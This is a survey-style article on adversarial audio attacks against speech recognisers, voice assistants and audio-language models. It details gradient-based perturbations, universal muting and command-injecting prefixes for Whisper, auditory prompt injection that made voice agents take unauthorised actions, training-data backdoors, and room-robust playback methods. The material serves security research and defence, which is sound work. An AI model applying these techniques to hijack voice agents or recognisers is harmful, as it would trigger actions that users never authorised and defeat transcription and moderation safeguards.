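# Attacks on deployed AI systems with AI-crafted inputs, and the case of manipulated voice commands

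## How voice systems turn sound into actions, and how an attacker can use AI against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In one large family of attacks, the attacker makes an input, such as a picture, text or sound, that causes an unmodified system to do what the attacker wants. Voice systems are the best-studied case in which such an input can trigger an action. Phones, smart speakers and cars take spoken commands, and researchers have made recordings that people hear as speech, music or noise but a voice system treats as a command. Attackers often use AI to make these recordings.

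### From sound to action

When someone says "Hey Siri, unlock the front door" to a phone, the sound makes a thin plate in the microphone vibrate, which produces a changing voltage. A converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals and rounds each measurement to a whole number. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 of these measurements, or samples, a second, each a 16-bit number between −32,768 and 32,767. The sampling rate has to be twice the highest frequency being recorded, so this rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. That is ample for speech, since *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives the band that matters for clear recognition as 300 to 3,400 hertz.

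The assistant does nothing with this stream until it detects the wake word. Wake-word detectors make mistakes, and *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Siri starting up at the words "Are you serious?" Many assistants also run speaker verification, which checks that the voice belongs to the owner. The software extracts a set of features from the incoming voice, compares them with the owner's features on file, and accepts the speaker if the similarity passes a threshold. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence in which the system processes the command only after that check.

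The speech recogniser, the model that turns recorded speech into text, usually works on a condensed version of the samples. Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, is typical. Its software cuts the sound into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it computes the logarithm of the sound's strength in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates the ear by resolving low frequencies more finely than high ones. A frequency of f hertz corresponds to m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels, so the step from 100 to 200 hertz spans about 133 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz spans only about 15.

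The imitation is coarse, so what this step extracts differs from what a person hears. *SoK*, an earlier survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), describes a class of attacks that exploit these differences. Since engineers write the step by hand and many systems share it, these attacks need little knowledge of the model behind it.

The recogniser then turns the sound into a transcript. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser that many of the early attacks used, gives a probability for every letter in each of 50 frames a second. Its raw output for the word "lock" might be "ll-oo-ckk", where the dash is a blank. Deleting repeated letters and then the blanks leaves "lock". Many different raw strings reduce to the same word, so a search procedure has to look for the most probable phrase. Whisper instead produces the text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the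 sound and the text so far. Another program uses the transcript to identify the device and the action, so a wrong transcript leads to a wrong action. Given "unlock the front door", it passes the order to the service that runs the lock.

Some attacks on this chain target the hardware and need no machine learning. Researchers have injected commands by aiming lasers at microphones and by using ultrasound, which microphones can pick up even though it is above 20,000 hertz, the upper limit of human hearing.

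### When a model takes in the sound directly

An audio-language model, a large language model that takes sound as well as text as input, shortens the chain. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes early versions that put a speech recogniser before a text model and a speech synthesiser after it, which lost acoustic detail and added delay. Newer versions feed the sound to the language model itself. Some convert it into tokens from a fixed list, the same kind of unit the model uses for text. Others use a small network called an adapter to map acoustic features into the numerical space where the model represents words, and a hybrid design does both.

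An audio-language model can respond to sound without first producing a transcript, so a filter that reads transcripts may have nothing to check. The more serious change is that the model has to distinguish the user's instructions from recordings supplied as data, when both can arrive as sound. An older assistant treats whatever follows the wake word as a command, but users also give an audio-language model recordings to work on, such as a meeting to summarise or a song to identify. In auditory prompt injection, a third party exploits this difficulty by supplying sound that makes the model follow the third party's instruction instead of the user's.

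The harm an attack can cause depends on what the model can do. A voice agent combines a speech recogniser or an audio-language model with tools, which may let it search the web, download files or send email. Chen and colleagues used their AudioHijack attack to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take actions that their users had not authorised.

### Adversarial examples, and how poisoning differs

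An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, often one the attacker chose. The change is the perturbation. The standard illustration is a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda and added a pattern too faint to see, and an image classifier called GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records. They computed the pattern as

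η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the output more wrong, and the method moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

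Goodfellow and colleagues explain the large effect of small perturbations by addition. A model that multiplies its inputs x by weights w and sums them will produce w·x + w·η on the altered input x + η. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. Each change is too small to notice, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and one second of sound has 16,000. This explanation is plausible for large networks because much of their behaviour is close to linear. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) mentions another possibility, that models may rely on fragile features with no counterpart in human perception.

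Speech is harder to attack than pictures because a speech recogniser outputs a whole phrase rather than one label from a list. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added faint perturbations to recordings to make DeepSpeech transcribe them as any phrase they chose. They succeeded in every case they tried, with altered recordings more than 99.9% similar to the originals. They had the model's parameters and fed it the audio files directly instead of playing them aloud in a room.

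In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the model or its training data before anyone uses the model. A common aim is a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger that the attacker can present later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning can therefore take very few documents, but it requires access to the training data, and Wang and colleagues note that attackers on commercial voice systems usually lack that access. They also describe a borderline case, FenceSitter, which hides its trigger in the recordings a user makes when enrolling for speaker verification. An adversarial example exploits a fault already in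 the model its developer shipped, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the model or its training data.

### Three uses of AI by an attacker

The panda image and Carlini and Wagner's recordings both came from optimising an input against a model. To do this with sound, the attacker's program alters a recording repeatedly and keeps the changes that bring the output of the target, or of a stand-in, closer to the one the attacker wants. A listener may notice noise or nothing at all, but should not make out a command.

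An attacker can also use a speech synthesiser to clone a voice. From samples of someone's voice, the synthesiser can produce new speech that sounds like that person, either from written text or by converting a recording of another speaker. Anybody in the room would understand the spoken command, but the cloned voice deceives the check on who is speaking. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no knowledge of the verification model, which makes cloning a threat to every system that relies on a voice to identify the speaker. Cloning and optimising inputs differ in technique rather than target, since researchers have also optimised inputs against speaker verification.

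In the third use, an AI agent designs the attack. Given a goal, a language model that can write and run code proposes a method, tests it and revises it based on the result. It may produce an optimised sound, a cloned voice or a new algorithm for making either. A high success rate for the finished sound is therefore weak evidence of the agent's ability. Better measures are how much of a human researcher's work the agent replaced and whether it found anything that existing methods would have missed.

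### Threat models

A claim that an attack "works" means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what they control, what result they want, and who must not notice the attack.

The attacker's knowledge of the system makes the largest difference. In a full-access, or white-box, attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients like the one in the panda formula. In a closed-model, or black-box, attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs. A system might return only "lock", or it might return "lock" with 90% probability, "look" with 7% and "lokk" with 3%. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell whether a small change helped. The attacker can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs. Wang and colleagues say an accurate estimate takes 1,000 queries or more, and providers charge for queries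 and limit them. In intermediate cases, the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. Abdullah and colleagues add an extreme case, in which a caller suspects that software is transcribing the phone line but can never see a transcript.

An attacker without full access to a closed model can optimise an adversarial example against a model with open parameters and hope that it also works on the closed one. This is called transfer, and it often succeeds with images. With speech, Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser with the same architecture, training data, settings and random starting point. That was strong evidence that commercial assistants were safer than laboratory results implied. The conclusion holds less well for audio-language models, because many providers publish the model itself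 or a closely related one, and even a related model brings an attacker much nearer to full access.

Attackers also differ in how much control they have over the input. Giving the system an audio file directly is easiest, because the sound arrives unchanged. An over-the-air attack plays the sound through a loudspeaker for a microphone to pick up, and echo, distance, background noise and cheap equipment can all destroy a delicate perturbation. Telephone lines and MP3 compression also degrade it. With audio-language models, attackers also differ in how much of the conversation they control. In a jailbreak, an attempt to get forbidden content out of a model, the attacker is the user and writes the whole input. In auditory prompt injection, the attacker supplies one recording and can't know what the user will ask about it.

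An untargeted attack succeeds if the system produces any wrong output. This is seldom useful against speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner remark that making a recogniser misspell "sentence" hardly helps an adversary. In a targeted attack, the system has to produce a specific output that the attacker chose, and some outputs are harder to produce than others. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that turning "lock" into "clock" may be easier than turning it into "open".

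Finally, an attacker who plays a sound while the victim is in the room has to make it seem harmless, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model has nobody to deceive. The victim may hear nothing, meaningless noise, or seemingly clean speech or music that hides the command. The ordinary sound that hides the perturbation is called the carrier. The provider may also be watching, and can easily spot a thousand near-identical queries.

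Chen and colleagues' formal statement of auditory prompt injection shows how the answers combine. The attacker wants an altered recording x̂ such that

Behaviour(M(x̂, c)) = B and Similarity(x̂, x) > δ,

where M is the model, x the original recording, B the behaviour the attacker chose, c whatever the user says or types, and δ a required level of likeness (here a threshold, not a perturbation). The attack has to work for values of c that the attacker has never seen. They assume full access to M, which is a strong assumption, and control of the recording alone, which is a weak one.

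An attacker may also know what defence a system uses, and an attack designed with that knowledge to beat the defence is called adaptive. NIST asks for tests with adaptive attacks because defences in this field have a long record of failing them. It cites one group that got past 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory attacks with full access to a model show that a harmful input exists and how faint it can be. Defenders are right to measure this worst case, but it doesn't show whether anyone without the model's parameters could find the same input. Loudspeaker tests show that an attack works in the rooms and on the equipment used in the test, so a result from a bedroom is poor evidence that the attack would work in a moving car.

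Tests on commercial products come closest to what an attacker would face, but their results go out of date quickly because vendors change their systems without notice. Wang and colleagues ran six kinds of attack against products including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and the products held up better than earlier research had led them to expect. Those results are evidence against the attacks they tested, but not against later ones. Experiments on voice agents can show that a sound makes an agent send an email or start a download, but only with the tools and permissions used in the experiment. An agent that asks before sending may behave quite differently. Experiments in which AI designs the attack measure what the attacking agent achieved with a given target, budget and amount of human help, but they don't measure how many attackers use such agents.

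Stopping every known attack is a fairly easy test for a defence. The result is weak evidence of security unless testers also try adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around that particular defence, and even then it covers only the attacks they thought of.

Incident records are the only direct evidence of what attackers do, but they are also the most incomplete. Victims can't report a hidden command they never notice, and records often lack details of how the attacker made the input. The few detailed cases can involve simpler methods than expected. NIST reports that when researchers examined images that had confused a commercial phishing-page detector, they found that attackers had cropped, masked and blurred pictures, with no sign of optimisation.

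## Laboratory attacks with full access to the speech recogniser

An attacker with full access to a speech recogniser can try as many alterations to a recording as computing time allows, without a provider monitoring the queries. Researchers have attacked recognisers this way since at least 2017. Their attacks can stay quiet largely for mathematical reasons.

### Why a faint change can have a large effect

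A worked case shows how far the small changes in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument can add up. Suppose that a crude detector reports a command when the weighted sum of a recording's samples, w·x, is high enough. If an attacker moves each sample by e in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by

e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For one second of sound, n = 16,000. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size and e = 0.001 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. In 16-bit terms, each sample moves by about 33 steps out of 32,768. The aligned change shifts the total by 16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16. With random noise of the same size, each sample is independently equally likely to go up or down, so most of the changes cancel, typically leaving a shift of 0.01 × 0.001 × √16,000, or about 0.0013. Both changes have the same energy, but the aligned one moves the total about 126 times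 as far. This ratio is √n, so it grows with the length of the recording and reaches 400 for ten seconds of sound.

A test with random noise is therefore a poor guide to this kind of attack. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misread 89.4% of adversarial pictures of handwritten digits. The same kind of network, trained on pictures with random noise, still misread 86.2%.

No real recogniser is a single weighted sum, and the linear argument holds only roughly for deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into regions, and the output changes in proportion to changes in the input within each region, but at different rates in different regions. If the linear account were complete, a small perturbation would leave the input in the region where it started. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports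 that the original and altered inputs were in different regions, with more borders along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems right for the assumption as stated, but it doesn't rule out a looser version in which many small changes still add up while their effect varies along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves noted that the linear estimate overstates the damage to networks with several layers.

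The linear approximation breaks down sooner with speech. Carlini and Wagner tried a single gradient-sign step against DeepSpeech. At first, the step brought the output closer to the target phrase, even faster than moving directly towards an adversarial example they had already found, but the improvement stopped well short of the target. They attributed this to non-linearity from the preprocessing and the many rounds of computation in the recurrent network. A single step could still garble a transcript, but to produce a chosen phrase they had to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

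### How a recogniser scores a whole sentence

To take those steps, the attacker needs a single number that measures how far the output is from the target sentence. DeepSpeech's developers needed the same measure for training and used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which works even though nobody has marked which frame each letter falls in.

Suppose a recording has three frames and the target is "no". Five raw strings reduce to that word once the software has merged repeated letters and dropped the blanks: "nno", "noo", "n-o", "no-" and "-no". Each of these is an alignment of "no". The probability of an alignment is the product of its letters' probabilities, frame by frame, and the probability of the word is the sum over all five. Say the recogniser gives these values:

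| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Then "noo" has probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196, "nno" and "n-o" have 0.147 each, "no-" has 0.056 and "-no" has 0.042. The sum is 0.588, so "no" is more likely than not although no single alignment reaches 0.2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum:

CTC loss = −log Σ Pr(π), summed over all alignments π of the target,

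which here is about 0.53. It falls towards zero as the word becomes certain. A five-second recording has 250 frames and far too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm obtains the sum without listing them.

In training, a developer holds the recordings fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower this loss. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

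Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack sets that loss against the size of the perturbation. Given a recording x and a target phrase t, their program looks for the perturbation δ that

minimises |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

The first term, the sum of the squared changes to the samples, keeps the perturbation small. The second term, in which ℓ is the CTC loss, pulls the transcript towards t, and c sets the balance between the two. The limit τ caps the perturbation's loudness. The program starts with a high cap, uses gradient descent to find a perturbation that produces t, then lowers the cap and repeats until it finds no further solution. At each gradient descent step, it traces the gradient from the loss back through the network and the preprocessing to the raw samples. Earlier work had found it difficult to pass the gradient through the preprocessing.

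The loudness measure, dBₓ(δ), is 20 · log₁₀ of the perturbation's largest sample divided by the recording's largest sample, so quieter perturbations have more negative values. If a recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, the result is −31 dB. Because the measure depends only on the two peaks, a steady hiss that a listener would notice in the pauses between words can still rate as quiet.

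Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 recordings in the test set of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, and chose ten wrong phrases at random as targets for each. A single misspelling counted as failure. The attack succeeded on every pair of recording and phrase, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB relative to the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval was wide, from −15 to −45 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is 18% of the recording's. One example took about an hour to generate on a single consumer graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card generated ten at once.

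A second stage reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB. The CTC loss rewards changes that make a letter more certain even when it is already the most probable, which makes the added sound louder than necessary. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that gives no further reward once a letter is the most probable in its frame. The fainter examples worked reliably only against a simple decoder that picks the most probable letter in each frame. Against the more thorough search that recognisers often use, the output was usually close to the target but not identical.

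The attack also worked on sound with no speech in it. DeepSpeech transcribed five-second clips of classical music as sentences the attacker had chosen, with perturbations at a mean of −20 dB. The attack could even put a chosen character in each of DeepSpeech's 50 frames a second, at −18 dB. Silence was the easiest target, and perturbations below −45 dB were enough to remove any phrase from the transcript. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can suppress unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly match the target phrase.

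Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played aloud. Random noise added to the file could also disable the faintest ones, even when it was too weak to affect how ordinary recordings were transcribed. Perturbations that withstood such noise were about 10 dB louder, and those that withstood MP3 compression were about 15 dB louder. In the same year, another group's CommanderSong attack produced hidden commands that worked when played through a loudspeaker. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) contradicted the claim that the perturbations were nearly inaudible, writing in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify them in existing targeted attacks. They hid their own perturbations beneath louder sounds in the recording and still succeeded with every full-sentence target.

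### Whisper, noise and optimised noise

DeepSpeech was an early system trained on comparatively little speech, so a better recogniser might have resisted these attacks. Whisper was the obvious test because OpenAI trained it on about 680,000 hours of recordings, and it copes very well with background noise and unfamiliar speakers. Olivier and Raj attacked it soon after its release (*There is more than one kind of robustness*, 2022).

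They reported damage as word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Added words can push it above 100%. They measured the perturbation by signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the speech relative to that of the perturbation, so a higher number means a fainter perturbation. At 40 dB the speech has 10,000 times the power of the perturbation. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. The error rates come from 75 LibriSpeech sentences and the targeted results from 17.

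| Model | Error rate, clean speech | Error rate, white noise as strong as the speech | Error rate, optimised perturbation at 40 dB | Targeted successes out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 |

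For the largest model, white noise as powerful as the speech did about as much damage as an optimised perturbation with a ten-thousandth of that power. This is the gap between 0.0013 and 0.16 again, in a real recogniser. SpeechBrain and Whisper small are of similar size, but Whisper small was trained on several hundred times as much speech. The extra training speech cut the error rate in noise from 89% to 52% but barely changed the error rate under attack. Larger versions of Whisper held up better, but a recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong is still of little use for captions.

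In the targeted attack, Whisper had to output exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The CTC loss doesn't fit Whisper, which writes its text piece by piece, so Olivier and Raj added up the losses for each piece of the target. They had to give the first piece extra weight because it was unusually hard to control. With only 17 recordings, each success changes the success rate by about six percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, yet the successes averaged 29.5 dB for the medium model and 26.6 dB for the large one, so at least some were louder than that threshold allows.

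Multilingual versions of Whisper first detect the language being spoken, and this step was even easier to disrupt. A perturbation at 45 dB that changed the detected language raised the error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian above 100%.

### One sound for any speech

Computing time was the practical obstacle. On Whisper medium, a garbling perturbation took about two minutes to compute and a targeted one about 25, and each worked only for the recording it was computed from. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, raises the same objection to most earlier attacks. An attacker can't prepare such a perturbation for a sentence that somebody is about to say.

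Carlini and Wagner asked in 2018 whether a universal perturbation exists, a single sound that works on any speech. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found one that disrupted recognition when added to different recordings. Attackers optimise such a perturbation over many recordings at once so that it can't depend on the details of any of them. Olivier and Raj made one for Whisper's language detector from only 70 sentences, and it raised error rates on new sentences by 20 to 40 percentage points. A universal perturbation still has to play throughout the whole utterance.

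Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, put the sound in front of the speech instead. Whisper ends every transcript with a special marker, and once it has produced the marker it stops. They looked for a short segment s that makes the marker the first thing Whisper produces, whatever follows, by maximising

Pr(end | s ⊕ x₁) × Pr(end | s ⊕ x₂) × … × Pr(end | s ⊕ x_J),

where x₁ to x_J are training recordings and ⊕ means "followed by". The segment lasted 0.64 seconds, and a cap on its amplitude kept it quieter than typical speech. It probably sounds like static.

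Raina and colleagues made a segment for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on LibriSpeech recordings they had not used in training. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty, compared with none without the attack. A random segment of the same length had no effect. On three other collections, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts, the segments produced empty transcripts for at least 92% of recordings. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then it removed much of the text.

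Raina and colleagues tested segments trained on transcription while Whisper was translating foreign speech into English. The segments silenced the tiny model at least 94% of the time, but the medium model only 10.5% of the time for French and 15.5% for Korean. They found that a segment was unlikely to work on a model it had not been trained on, although they could train a single segment on several models together.

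Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested the muting method and other attacks on Whisper small. Muting raised the word error rate from 4.75% to 99.5%, while a standard gradient attack tailored to each recording raised it to 61%. The universal muting sound did more damage because it targeted Whisper's stopping rule, and an empty transcript gets every word wrong. Most of the defences they tested brought the error rate under muting below 8%. Their own attack converts the speech into the internal features of another speech model, alters those features, and synthesises new audio from them, rather than adding noise to the recording. It raised Whisper small's word error rate to 75%.

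### Prefixes that dictate text

An attacker who wants to trigger an action has to add text to the transcript, which muting can't do. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) extended the idea to adding text and tested it on 13 open recognisers: six versions of Whisper, three of wav2vec 2.0 (a Meta recogniser that uses CTC) and four from Meta's newer Omnilingual ASR suite. They trained 29 prefixes of about a second each, one for each model and purpose, on one part of LibriSpeech and tested them on another.

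One kind of prefix is meant to insert a phrase at the start of the transcript and leave the rest unchanged. The phrase "Give me a wrong answer" appeared at the start in 97.6% of attempts on average, from 92% for Whisper small to 100% for one Omnilingual model. Fewer than 5% of the later words changed on wav2vec 2.0 and the Omnilingual models, which fits Liu and colleagues' description of the rest of the transcript as largely undisturbed. On Whisper, 10 to 21% changed, and a user who read the transcript might well notice.

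Another kind of attack replaces everything the speaker says with a sentence of the attacker's choosing, again "OK Google, browse to evil.com". It makes the recogniser write that sentence and then the end marker, so the speech never reaches the transcript. Liu and colleagues give an average success rate of 93.4%, though the individual results in their table average 94.4%. The lowest was 83.9%, for Whisper large-v3, and the highest was 99.6%, for Whisper small. They report this attack only for the eight models that write their text piece by piece. A CTC recogniser scores each frame separately and has no end marker to exploit, so a sound at the beginning has little effect on what comes later.

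Four years earlier, Olivier and Raj had made Whisper large output the same sentence for 14 of 17 recordings, but they had to optimise the attack separately for each one. The universal prefix worked about as well on large-v3, with speech that had not been used to create it. The comparison somewhat favours the newer attack, because the prefix has a second of audio to itself and doesn't have to be hidden under speech. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without further work such prefixes may sound like distorted speech, and they shaped later versions to resemble a phone notification or a car horn.

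A third kind of attack just ruins the transcript. It raised the word error rate to about 100% on the Whisper models, and to 151% and 181% on the two Omnilingual models, whose transcripts contained more errors than there were spoken words.

These success rates cannot be compared directly because the papers define success differently. Carlini and Wagner required the exact phrase. Liu and colleagues counted an inserted phrase as a success if the transcript began with it. *DUAP* (2026) presents a universal perturbation, trained on 500 recordings with Whisper small, that attacks speech recognition and speaker recognition together. Its attack on the transcript counts as successful when at least half the characters differ from the original, even if the transcript contains no words the attacker wanted.

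### Tailoring the sound to live speech

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, returned to tailored perturbations and tried to generate them fast enough for live speech. Their system transcribes the first few seconds of an utterance, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next words. A separate network uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to generate a perturbation for the following three seconds. The attack targeted wav2vec 2.0 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, which makes the perturbations much louder than any Olivier and Raj used.

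The attack raised the word error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%. Under the same conditions, a universal perturbation reached 17.4%, and the generator without any text reached 15.2%. White noise of the same strength changed the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

That best case assumes that the perturbation is ready the instant the system stops listening, but Xie and colleagues' system takes 0.6 seconds on average to make one. With a one-second delay, the language model still helps, but by far less than the headline figure. The error rate averages 17.0% over the four listening times they tried, against 14.2% without the text and 12.2% for the universal perturbation.

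The comparison with a gradient attack also calls for caution. The new attack produced an error rate of 35.6%, against 17.0% for the gradient attack, even though the gradient attack had the whole recording and the correct transcript. Both worked under the same loudness limit, so the gradient attack could in principle have found any perturbation that the generator found. It must have stopped short of the best solution, which makes it a weak baseline. The new attack's advantage also doesn't seem to come from guessing the coming words correctly, because the error rate fell to 23.5% when Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with the recogniser's own transcript of those words.

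### From a weak model to a working attack

By 2026, researchers with full access had found the weakness in DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and Omnilingual ASR, and neither new architectures nor far more training data had removed it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats full-access results as an upper bound on how well attacks can work, because production systems rarely expose their internals. That is a fair warning against expecting outsiders to have the same success. But the figures are lower bounds on the models' vulnerability, since a better search might find a stronger attack, as Xie and colleagues' weak gradient attack illustrates.

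Full access is more realistic for some products than for others. Liu and colleagues argue that it is often realistic because companies deploy open recognisers or close relatives of them. An attacker still has to know which recogniser a product uses. Xie and colleagues' perturbations for wav2vec 2.0 left Whisper small within about 1.5 points of its normal error rate, so an attacker who guesses wrong may add faint noise to the audio with little effect on the transcript. Liao and colleagues' resynthesised speech transferred much better between models, raising the error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 model to 42% after optimisation on Whisper small alone. However, it only garbles the transcript and doesn't let the attacker choose the words.

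The experiments also do not show who would have a reason to use these attacks. "Browse to evil.com" is a placeholder, and both groups that used it against Whisper say any other sentence would do. Less dramatic uses are more plausible. Raina and colleagues suggest that someone could mute Whisper to get hateful speech past automatic moderation, or use the same sound to keep a private conversation from automated transcription. Olivier and Raj make a similar point about platforms that filter uploads. An attacker gives such a platform the audio file directly, so the laboratory conditions are close to the real ones, whereas a command for a phone or a car must first get through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

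## Attacks played through loudspeakers, and what listeners hear

Sounds that fool a speech recogniser when supplied as audio files often fail when played aloud. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) found this with CMU Sphinx, an open recogniser of an older kind that does not use a neural network. They used its parameters to synthesise harsh noises that it transcribed as commands. When they played the noises through a loudspeaker and recorded them, Sphinx no longer transcribed them as the intended commands.

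### What a loudspeaker and a room do to a sound

The attack failed partly because the optimisation had filled the waveform with sharp spikes, which a loudspeaker's membrane can't move fast enough to reproduce. Carlini and colleagues penalised the spikes, but Sphinx still failed to recognise the commands. They then added playback and recording to the optimisation. Their program played each candidate sound, recorded it, measured how far the recorded features were from the target, corrected for the difference and tried again, 50 times for each short frame. The command "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours to make, and the file was tuned to the loudspeaker used to make it.

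Rooms add echoes. Sound reaches the microphone directly and then again after bouncing off the walls, ceiling and furniture. A room's impulse response, h, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted a single click. Any other sound is a series of clicks of different strengths, so the recording is a sum of delayed and scaled copies. The name for this operation is convolution:

x_h(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + … + h(M−1)·x(n−M+1),

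where x(n) is the nth sample played, x_h(n) the nth sample recorded and M the length of the impulse response in samples.

In a room with only one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and travelling 3.4 metres farther, the echo arrives about 10 milliseconds late. That is 160 samples at 16,000 a second, so the microphone records x_h(n) = x(n) + 0.5·x(n−160). A tone at 100 hertz repeats every 10 milliseconds, so its echo lines up with it and the recorded tone is 1.5 times as strong as the original. At 150 hertz the echo arrives half a cycle out of step and halves the tone's strength. This pattern repeats at higher frequencies, and it shifts if somebody moves the phone. People and recognisers can still understand speech because they have had plenty of exposure to speech in rooms. A faint perturbation works only if thousands of small changes add up in one direction, but the echoes strengthen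 some of those changes and weaken others.

Real rooms have many echoes. Engineers summarise them by the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels.

Background noise and the device's own processing also weaken these attacks. The phones that Carlini and colleagues tested failed to detect speech from more than 3.5 metres away, or when it was less than 5 decibels above the background noise. The researchers suspected that the software discards distant sounds by design.

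### Optimising for many rooms at once

An attacker who could measure the room's impulse response could optimise for it, but few attackers would get the chance. The usual solution came from work on pictures. Athalye and colleagues had 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle, because they had optimised its surface for the average over many viewpoints. This method is called expectation over transformation. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, replaced the viewpoints with rooms and looked for the sound x′ that maximises

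E[ Pr(y′ | x′ ∗ h) ], averaged over rooms h drawn from H,

where y′ is the target phrase, ∗ stands for convolution and H is a range of possible rooms. Their rooms were simulated boxes between 2 and 15 metres long and wide, with the reverberation time and the positions of loudspeaker and microphone also chosen at random. No program can average over every such room. Theirs drew one room, improved the sound for a few steps, and drew another. Convolution is only multiplication and addition, so the gradient passes through the simulated room back to the samples.

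The search averages results across rooms, so it keeps the changes that work in most of them, and these tend to be louder. When Schönherr and colleagues modelled a longer stretch of echo, the signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, fell from 7.6 to 3.2 decibels.

Qin and colleagues had used the same average in 2019 against Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, but tested the result only in simulated rooms. Other researchers use recorded impulse responses. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses 615 of them to make perturbations that protect speakers from unwanted transcription. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines recorded echoes with clips of other people's speech to make music that misleads translation software in a noisy room.

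A cruder approach does not model the room's acoustics. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and added random noise at each step of the optimisation to represent any distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone. They argued that in a home or office the equipment distorts the sound more than the background noise does.

### How often the sounds worked

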